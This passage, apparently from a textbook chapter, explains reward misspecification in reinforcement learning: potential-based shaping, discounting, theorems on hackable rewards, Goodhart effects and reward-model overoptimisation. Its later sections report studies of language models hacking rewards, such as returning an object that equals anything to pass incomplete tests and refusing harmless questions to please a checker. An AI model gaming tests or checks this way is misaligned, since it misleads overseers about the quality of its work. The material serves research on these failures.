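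The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent starts next to both, in a state with a potential of 0. With shaping, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the bad one 1,000γ, so the bad one is worth more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero solves the problem. Grześ points out that the same rule applies when a time limit ends an episode. The state the agent is in at that moment must be given zero potential, even if it has a different potential when the agent passes through it in another episode.

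In a task that never ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero by itself, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe in general, apart from rescaling the original reward. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't count on it.

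Shaping with a potential would have kept the bicycle from riding in circles. In Klassen's example, each state closer to the goal has a potential 3 points higher than the last. With no discounting, a step forward adds the bonus of 3 and a step back subtracts 3, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as without shaping.

The ideal potential for a state is the expected return from that state under the optimal policy. Klassen notes that this choice makes learning easy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, using the same kind of values directly as rewards leads to the worst possible policy. Both methods use the same information, but a potential rewards the agent for a change in value, while an ordinary reward gives it the value again at every step.

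### The faulty height test as a potential

Suppose the brick experiment had used its faulty height test as a potential Φ, equal to 0.25 whenever the measured point is at least 3 cm above the table and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the only other reward is 1 point per step for stacked bricks. When the arm tips the brick over, the arm earns 0.99 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.2475. At each later step with the brick still tipped, it earns 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.0025. On the last step the potential drops to zero, so the arm loses 0.25. After discounting, the total is exactly zero, however long the brick stays tipped. In the actual experiment, the arm earned at least 0.25 at every step when the brick passed the height test.

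If the designers forgot to set the final potential to zero, an arm that left the brick tipped at the end of a 150-step episode would keep 0.25 × 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 0.055 points. The mistake would hardly matter here, because a stacked brick would earn four times as much in a single step at that point.

A wrong measure of progress does not change which policy is best if it is added to the reward as a potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to use potentials from an AI model, even though they may be incorrect.

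Potential-based shaping would not have fixed the simpler task, in which the arm only had to grasp the brick. The height test was the main reward in that task, and potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the main reward, even if that policy tips the brick over.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem covers the best policy, but not how long an agent takes to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as giving the agent initial estimates of how good its actions are. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but the agent has to unlearn the false estimates from a bad one, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that this can slow learning by any amount.

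Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on small grid worlds. In one, the agent sees only nearby cells and has to cross a line of lava through a single gap to reach a goal. The ordinary reward comes only at the goal. They tried two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around the obstacles. They also tried a naive bonus, which rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The table shows the results for the wider of two fields of view, with ten training runs in each row.

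| Extra reward | Success after training | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 28.9% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led the agent to the gap. The evidence for this was borderline with the wider view but clearer with the narrower one. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and the difference between 61% and 76% could be due to chance, since results varied a lot between runs. None of the 20 agents trained with the naive bonus, on this task and an easier one, learned to reach the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that stepping back and forth between two cells forever could earn about 2 points after discounting, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

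The deaths in lava result from the condition on final states. Both potentials start at −1 and rise to 0 at the goal. Falling into lava also ends the episode, so the condition requires lava to have a potential of 0 too. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 points for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The extra rewards add up to the same total over an episode whether it ends in lava or at the goal, and only the goal gives a further reward. Dying is therefore never the best policy, but an agent that has rarely or never reached the goal hasn't learned that yet.

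Even with the good potential, the shortest-path one, 3 of 10 agents went round in loops and never learned the easier task with the narrower view, although all 10 agents without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that agents received at every step, even for standing still, because the potentials were negative. They raised all the potentials to turn this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

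The proof also assumes that the program subtracts exactly the potential it added before. A designer can change the potentials during training, but the sum cancels only if the agent loses as much on leaving a state as it gained on arriving. Modern training methods often reuse old experience and rescale rewards automatically, which can make these amounts unequal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the guarantee still holds under such methods.

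### The discount factor and the end of an episode

A reward function can list the right rewards and still lead to the wrong policy because of how the designer discounts them over time. Knox gives the example of an agent that can repeat either of two loops. One gives 1 point on the first step and nothing on the second, while the other gives nothing on the first and 2 points on the second. The first loop is better if the discount factor γ is below 0.5, and the second is better if it is above. If the designer cares about the total number of points, a low discount factor is as much of a mistake as a wrong reward, because it gives later points too little weight.

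A discount factor close to 1 can still make an agent short-sighted. Knox suggests calculating how long it takes for a reward to lose 90% of its value. For a self-driving car that makes ten decisions per second, this takes 2.2 seconds with γ = 0.9, 23 seconds with γ = 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, a collision one minute from now has almost no influence on what the car learns to do. The simulated robot arm made 20 decisions per second, so with γ = 0.95 a reward would lose 90% of its value in 2.2 seconds, which is why tipping the brick early could beat stacking it 5 seconds into the episode.

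Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the learning algorithm's, which engineers often set lower because that makes training more stable. A designer can therefore specify a task without discounting, as Knox recommends for tasks that end, and still train an agent that undervalues the future.

The rule for ending an episode also matters. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, with no discounting. Its best policy is to take the shortest way out. If the designer adds 2 points to every step, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, each step earns 1 point and the agent does best by never leaving. The same change would be harmless if every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, because it would add 200 points to every return.

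The theorem about potentials covers this case too. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 point per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −100, since 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. But the final state must have a potential of zero, so the agent should also get 100 points for the step that ends the episode, which makes up for the future points it gives up by leaving. A designer who adds only the 1 point per step omits those 100 points.

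The brick-stacking episodes had a fixed length of 150 steps. The designers could instead have given a single point for stacking and ended the episode there, while still giving 0.25 points per step for holding the brick. With little or no discounting, the best policy would then have been to hold the brick until the last moment and stack it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that per-step bonuses can favour this sort of delay. A one-time reward for the first grasp would remove the reason to wait, but the arm could still collect it by tipping the brick over.

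## When does an error in the reward lead to the wrong behaviour?

The size of an error in a reward function is a poor predictor of the harm it does. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, raising a single reward by 2 points makes the worst policy optimal, even though reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An error does harm only if it changes how some policies rank against each other and training ends up with a worse policy as a result.

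### Changes that leave the ranking intact

Doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies, and neither does adding the same number to every step of a fixed-length episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another harmless change. If an action has several possible outcomes, the designer may move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average reward for the action stays the same. Suppose a movement of a robot arm lifts a brick half the time. Every policy then has the same expected return whether the reward is 1 point for each success or 0.5 points for each attempt. The designer can also assign any reward to outcomes that can never happen.

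*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, this kind of redistribution and potential-based shaping. In a task that never ends, adding a constant is a form of shaping. The condition applies to one environment at a time. For example, if the bricks get heavier and the same movement succeeds only one time in ten, 0.5 points per attempt is five times too much.

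### Errors in places the system never goes

Most designers don't need a reward that matches the true ranking everywhere, because many errors concern situations that never come up. For example, the arbitrary reward Alice gave her robot for lava makes no difference on ground without lava. Suppose each ordinary step costs 1 point, a step on lava should cost 100, and Alice's reward makes it cost 5. On a map where the shortest route crosses one square of lava, the mistake matters only if the route around it is between 4 and 99 steps longer. If the detour is shorter than that, the robot avoids the lava under either reward, and if it is longer, the robot crosses the lava even with the correct penalty.

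The direction of an error matters too. If a reward overrates a bad situation, an agent that gets there by accident earns a high reward and learns to come back, whereas underrating a bad situation only teaches the agent to stay away, as the designer wanted. In the brick-stacking experiment, the height test presumably worked for upright bricks, so the error had no effect until the arm knocked one over and the reward reinforced that behaviour.

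### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out this kind of trouble altogether. Write J₁ for a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ for its expected return under the specified reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

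An error in the reward can lead to the wrong behaviour when policy π has a higher return than policy π′ under the specified reward but a lower return under the true reward. A learner that switches from π′ to π then raises its specified return and lowers its true return. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the specified reward counts only the attic, the specified reward and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the specified reward gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The specified reward omits the kitchen, but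 it never gives a higher score to a combination that is worth less to the owner.

This holds only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose it can toss a coin. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen and then tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom earns an average of 0.5 points under the specified reward and 1.5 under the true one. Cleaning only the attic is therefore better under the specified reward but worse under the true one, so the pair is hackable.

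Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable, and policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state. It requires the set of allowed policies to contain an open set, which means some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable on the allowed policies, and neither gives all of them the same return. Then the two rewards rank all the allowed policies identically. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two rewards must be constant, which leaves out the case of identical rankings.)

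The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action. Each weight is a count of how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. A policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and policies with equal return lie on a flat surface in that space.

Each of the two rewards has one such surface through any given policy. If the two surfaces cross, policies in a wedge between them have a higher specified return and a lower true return than the given policy. An open set of allowed policies includes nearby policies in every direction, so some of them lie in the wedge. The two surfaces must therefore coincide if the pair is unhackable. Because each reward's surfaces are flat and parallel, two rewards that agree on a small region of policies agree on all of them.

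The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set.

With a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. One way to find such a partner is to change the true reward gradually towards its opposite, avoiding any reward that makes all policies equal. Because there are finitely many policies, their ranking stays the same for a while, and the first change is that some policies become tied. The reward at that point is unhackable because, like the reward that ignores the kitchen, it has lost a distinction without reversing one.

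The policies that always take the same action in the same state form one such finite set. But a designer can't freely choose which distinctions between policies to drop. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four of these policies, and reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable rankings of them. For one of those 12 rankings, a reward function can make the two worst policies tie while keeping the rest of the order, but it can't make the middle two tie unless all four do.

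Most learners explore by choosing actions with some randomness, so the infinite case is usually the relevant one, and there the theorem implies that almost any misspecified reward is hackable. But a reward counts as hackable if switching between just one pair of policies would raise it while lowering the true reward. The loss may be tiny, and the learner may never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It even covers cases where a low-scoring policy happens to be very good, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't show how often misspecified rewards lead to worse behaviour. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards, and the true reward fell with only five of them.

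### How training runs into the problem

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure how often optimising a misspecified reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small environments, such as grid worlds and random networks of states, and made each specified reward by blending the true reward with another random one. They computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, starting from random behaviour. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. This figure can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens in real projects, because they counted any fall, however small, and random rewards may not resemble the mistakes that people make.

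The paper's explanation of why the true reward falls is more useful than the percentage. When policies are plotted by their visit counts, they fill a solid shape with flat faces, and a policy that picks actions at random lies inside it. If the directions in which the two rewards increase are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the direction of the specified reward also raises the true reward at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn to follow it, because continuing straight would push an action's probability below zero. The new direction still raises the specified reward but may lower the true one.

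On this account, a learner that starts from random behaviour and stops early benefits from a roughly correct reward and may avoid the harm. If a learner's starting policy is already on a face, its first steps are not as sure to help.

If the designer knows the largest possible angle between the specified reward and the true reward, a method from Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop optimising so that the true reward doesn't fall. In their experiments, stopping early prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

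### Why a high correlation is not enough

A designer might hope to avoid all this by checking that the two rewards are strongly correlated. But correlation is an average over many behaviours, while optimisation picks out the ones at the top. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours:

| Number of behaviours | Specified reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

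The correlation between the two rewards is about 0.92, which most people would consider excellent, but the behaviour with the highest specified reward is worthless. If the first row had 900 behaviours, the second 99 and the third still only one, the correlation would rise to 0.99 and the top-scoring behaviour would be just as worthless.

In real training, a learner doesn't try every behaviour. Suppose it tries a random sample of the original 100 and keeps the one with the highest specified reward, breaking ties at random.

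| Behaviours tried | Chance of finding the worthless top scorer | Average true reward of the one it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 22 | 22% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 |

Although the correlation is 0.92 in both cases, the reward is quite useful for a learner that tries 10 or 20 behaviours and useless for one that tries all of them. This example assumes that the learner is no more likely to find the worthless behaviour than any other, which may be far from true. For example, a learner is much more likely to tip a brick over by accident than to stack it.

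The learner's starting policy also matters. The correlation of 0.92 comes almost entirely from the difference between the 90 useless behaviours and the 9 good ones. Suppose the learner starts from a decent policy that picks only from the ten behaviours with a specified reward above zero. Among those ten the correlation is −1, so any change that raises the specified reward makes the learner's behaviour worse.

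*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines correlation relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. It counts optimising the specified reward as reward hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition seems closer to what designers worry about, since it ignores reversals between two policies that are both better than the base policy. But correlation under the base policy still doesn't guarantee that optimisation will improve on that policy. A learner that starts by picking among all 100 behaviours at random has an average true reward of 0.09, and full optimisation reduces it to zero.

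If the specified reward is close enough to the true reward, the loss in true return can be guaranteed to be small. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions and proves a bound on this loss. When a learner moves to a policy with an equal or higher return under the specified reward, any loss in true return, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, is at most a constant times the distance.

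The catch is the size of the constant. For a single choice among N behaviours, a short calculation gives a similar limit in terms of the correlation ρ (rho) across all of them. The top-scoring behaviour can fall short of the best one by at most

√(N(1 − ρ))

times the gap between the best and worst true rewards. With 100 behaviours and a correlation of 0.92, this comes to 2.8 times the gap, which is no limit at all. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the gap, the correlation would have to be 0.9999, and with a million behaviours it would have to be 0.99999999. A robot arm that chooses nine joint speeds 150 times in a row has far more than a million possible behaviours.

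### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies one specific kind of error, in which the reward includes only some of the things that people value.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot receives a reward that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the others, and it changes the world step by step until the reward is as high as it can be.

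If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and put the freed resources into an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state couldn't have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. In the table below, the starting values and the minimum of zero for each attribute are invented.

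| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

If the system raises revenue and engagement together and wastes nothing, it passes through the best possible state on its way to the bad one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that small increases in the reward are real improvements at first under two conditions. The reward has to cover the attributes that people currently value most relative to the resources they require, and the system must not destroy anything unless this increases its reward. A system that may destroy ignored attributes for no gain in reward can do harm from the first step.

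They also prove that the loss from full optimisation can be arbitrarily large, but this needs two stronger assumptions. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or very bad, and the minimum of some ignored attribute must be low enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects to both assumptions. The minimum may not be that low. If the recommender had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, for a true value of 12, full optimisation would have raised the true value to 14.1, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The first assumption excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit, but optimisation can clearly do harm even when there is such a limit.

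Neth suggests a simpler condition. If some ignored attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one, full optimisation always leaves people worse off. The recommender that starts at 18 meets this condition, since no feasible state without any diversity is worth more than 17.3. Neth's condition is easier to check in a real case than the original, because it depends on whether people would accept losing an attribute completely in exchange for anything else on offer. Like the original, it describes only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

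A reward that includes every attribute people value can still lead to the wrong behaviour. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that rise with every such attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. These rewards lead to a state where no attribute can increase unless another decreases, but every state of that kind is the result of some such reward. In the recommender example, a reward could include all four attributes and put almost all its weight on revenue. The system would then end up with a revenue of nearly 10 and very little of anything else, for a true value not much above 10, which is worse than the result of leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

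### Low error on the training data

Many systems now learn from a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data, usually human judgements. Engineers can check such a model by measuring its average error on examples like the ones it was trained on. In 2024, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a model with a low error on this check can still lead to a large loss after optimisation. For a given set of circumstances, a low enough error guarantees a small loss. But whatever level of error engineers accept, there are realistic kinds of training data for which that level isn't low enough.

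A reward model with a small average error can still lead to the wrong behaviour, because training changes what the system does and so takes it to situations that were rare in the data. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model is right everywhere except in one situation, which it rates at 1 when the correct reward is 0. If that situation makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, the average error is only 0.0001. But a policy that finds the situation and stays there gets a reward that is too high by 1 at every step. If a situation makes up a share p of the data, an average error of e allows an error of up to e/p in that situation. The average error is therefore reassuring only if it is much smaller than the share of the rarest situation that the system could reach.

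Engineers often try to prevent this by penalising the policy for moving away from the one it started with. Fluri and colleagues proved that large losses are still possible with these penalties. The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different actions have changed. If a system at first picks a certain answer once in 10,000 times and training makes it pick that answer every time, the divergence is only 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. For an answer that was originally one in a million, it is 13.8. Because the divergence grows slowly as the original answer gets rarer, a modest multiple of it may not outweigh a large error in the reward.

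Cross and colleagues suppose that researchers can guarantee that an agent's values match human values in all but a small fraction of possible states. They show that if no state is perfect by human standards, a single wrong state is enough for catastrophe. Their proof keeps the true value of every state except the worst, whose value it raises to the maximum, so the agent prefers that state to all others. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent can agree with its owners about the other three settings and still prefer the crash. If states vary continuously, such a catastrophic set of values exists however strict the test of the agent's values is, because the error can be confined to a region so small that the test almost never samples it.

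Both results assume an optimiser with unlimited power, which finds the spike however thin it is. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they call their construction "not particularly natural". Limited training would probably miss a single bad state among billions. The errors that matter most in practice are likely to be broader and easier for training to find, like the tipped brick.

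## Does a more capable learner make the problem worse?

A weak learner may do roughly what its designer wanted because it never finds the loophole in the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm might find an intricate, unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. If so, specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve. A reward function that has worked for years could then fail when someone uses it to train a larger network.

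This argument assumes that the loophole earns more than the intended behaviour and is harder to find. Tipping the brick over fits neither assumption well, because in the full stacking task it probably earned less than stacking, and an arm could do it by accident. A better learner would therefore have been more likely to learn to stack instead. More capability brings a learner closer to the optimal policy under the specified reward, which does harm if that policy is wrong but helps if it is right and weaker learners were getting stuck before reaching it.

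### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the argument in four simulated environments, where agents controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained networks on nine misspecified rewards and varied the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

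| Environment | Fault in the specified reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | uses average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | gives health too little weight | no | no |
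| COVID-19 | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalises shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on the reward that underweights smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although this misspecified reward had done no harm when they varied network size. The count of four harmless rewards therefore depends on which kind of capability increases.

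One experiment let the agent in the traffic simulation choose its acceleration more precisely, and another gave the agent in the epidemic simulation better information by testing more of the population at random. The true reward fell in both, though only slightly in the epidemic. But the specified reward stayed about the same. An agent that had found a better loophole should have scored higher on it, so these results support the argument less strongly.

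### The car that never merges

The clearest example of a sudden change is the highway case, in which larger networks stopped a car on the ramp to raise the average speed. For each car it controls, the agent observes the position and speed of that car and the cars just ahead and behind, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front.

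The cars behind a merging car therefore have to slow down, but the small networks learned to merge while slowing them only slightly. Stopping on the ramp can improve the average speed but worsen the average commute, as in the following invented example with 20 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp.

| | Merge | Stop on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
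| Average speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Average time to travel 1 km | 51.5 s | 90.9 s |

The last figure is based on an assumed time of 600 seconds for the cars on the ramp. If they waited longer, the average time would rise, but the average speed would stay at 22.7 m/s, because a car can't go slower than zero.

A car has few workable options between merging and stopping, since merging very slowly would hold up everyone behind it. This may be why the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. A designer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends isn't enough to catch such failures.

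It is less clear why only the larger networks stopped the car, since even a tiny network can represent a policy of braking and staying put. But the researchers enlarged both the network that chooses actions and the one that estimates returns. The larger networks may therefore have been better at learning that stopping yields a higher return, rather than at carrying it out.

Most of the faulty rewards would have passed a casual check. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the specified and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy, both when training was less than 1% complete and when the specified reward was highest. Of the cases they tested, only the highway reward for average speed had a negative correlation. The correlation usually fell during training but stayed high. It was still somewhat useful as a warning, because the most highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no reward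 hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

### Where larger networks did better

In one Riverraid experiment, the specified reward was for staying alive and not shooting, while the true reward was the game's own score, which includes points for destroying enemies. The larger networks did better on both rewards even though they shot less, because they steered better and survived much longer, and the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. The exceptions were some agents that exploited the bug that holds the plane still.

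The epidemic and insulin cases count as failures in the table, but the larger networks did well at what their rewards measured. In the epidemic case, the larger network imposed restrictions sooner than the smaller one, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a political penalty for restricting people while hospitals were still quiet.

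In the insulin case, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put the cost of an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so they used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they avoided.

### Optimising a learned reward model

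A learner can also optimise a reward further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of this on language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

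They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest specified reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. The true reward R, set to zero at the start, followed two curves:

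Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial improvement and β describes how strongly the curve bends downward. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and note that the second probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they proposed the first after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm.

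These curves mainly show the effect of more optimisation, although they are often cited as evidence that capability makes reward hacking worse. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its specified and true rewards was also almost the same. This is evidence against a harmful effect of capability, though it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might not hold for systems capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model.

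*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, so a weak learner can be more prone to a crude error than a strong one.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

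√min(K, log M),

where K is the permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1 million.

They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The best true reward followed the predicted curve closely, although with the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the rule holds more widely, designers can't keep up with stronger optimisation by collecting data at the same pace.

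### Changing only the size of the model

Several studies from 2026 trained language models of different sizes on the same faulty reward. Their results point in different directions.

The strongest support for the capability argument comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). They trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. This set had three known loopholes, one of which let a model pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the incomplete set but less than 10% of the complete set. By the end of training, the hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion.

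Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did not find that the problem worsened with model size. They trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI model to check each answer against a list of criteria and assign the reward. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% for all three sizes and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The larger models did, however, give better answers by the panel's standards.

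Replacing the checker mattered more than changing the size of the model. With a stronger checker, the share of criteria wrongly credited to the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that scale helped. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model judged which responses were hacks, such as refusing a harmless question, and which were worse than those of a baseline from before reinforcement learning.

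| Parameters | Hacks, form-only reward | Hacks, better reward | Worse than baseline, better reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Using a larger model did not make up for a worse reward. Under the form-only reward, increasing model size from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut the hacking rate by more than half, but 54.9% of the largest model's responses were still worse than the baseline, and training lowered average quality at every size. With the better reward, training raised average quality at every size, although many individual responses got worse.

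The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With the DAPO algorithm, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68%. The models and the judge all came from one family, so the judge may share some of the models' blind spots.

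The disagreement may arise because some loopholes are harder to exploit than others. Refusing every question takes no skill, so even the smallest model can do it. Writing an object that equals everything takes some knowledge of programming, which the 1.5-billion-parameter model may have lacked. Ordinary answers from a model of any size can trigger a simple checker's mistakes. This explanation fits the highway case less well, because stopping a car is easy, yet only the larger networks learned to do it.

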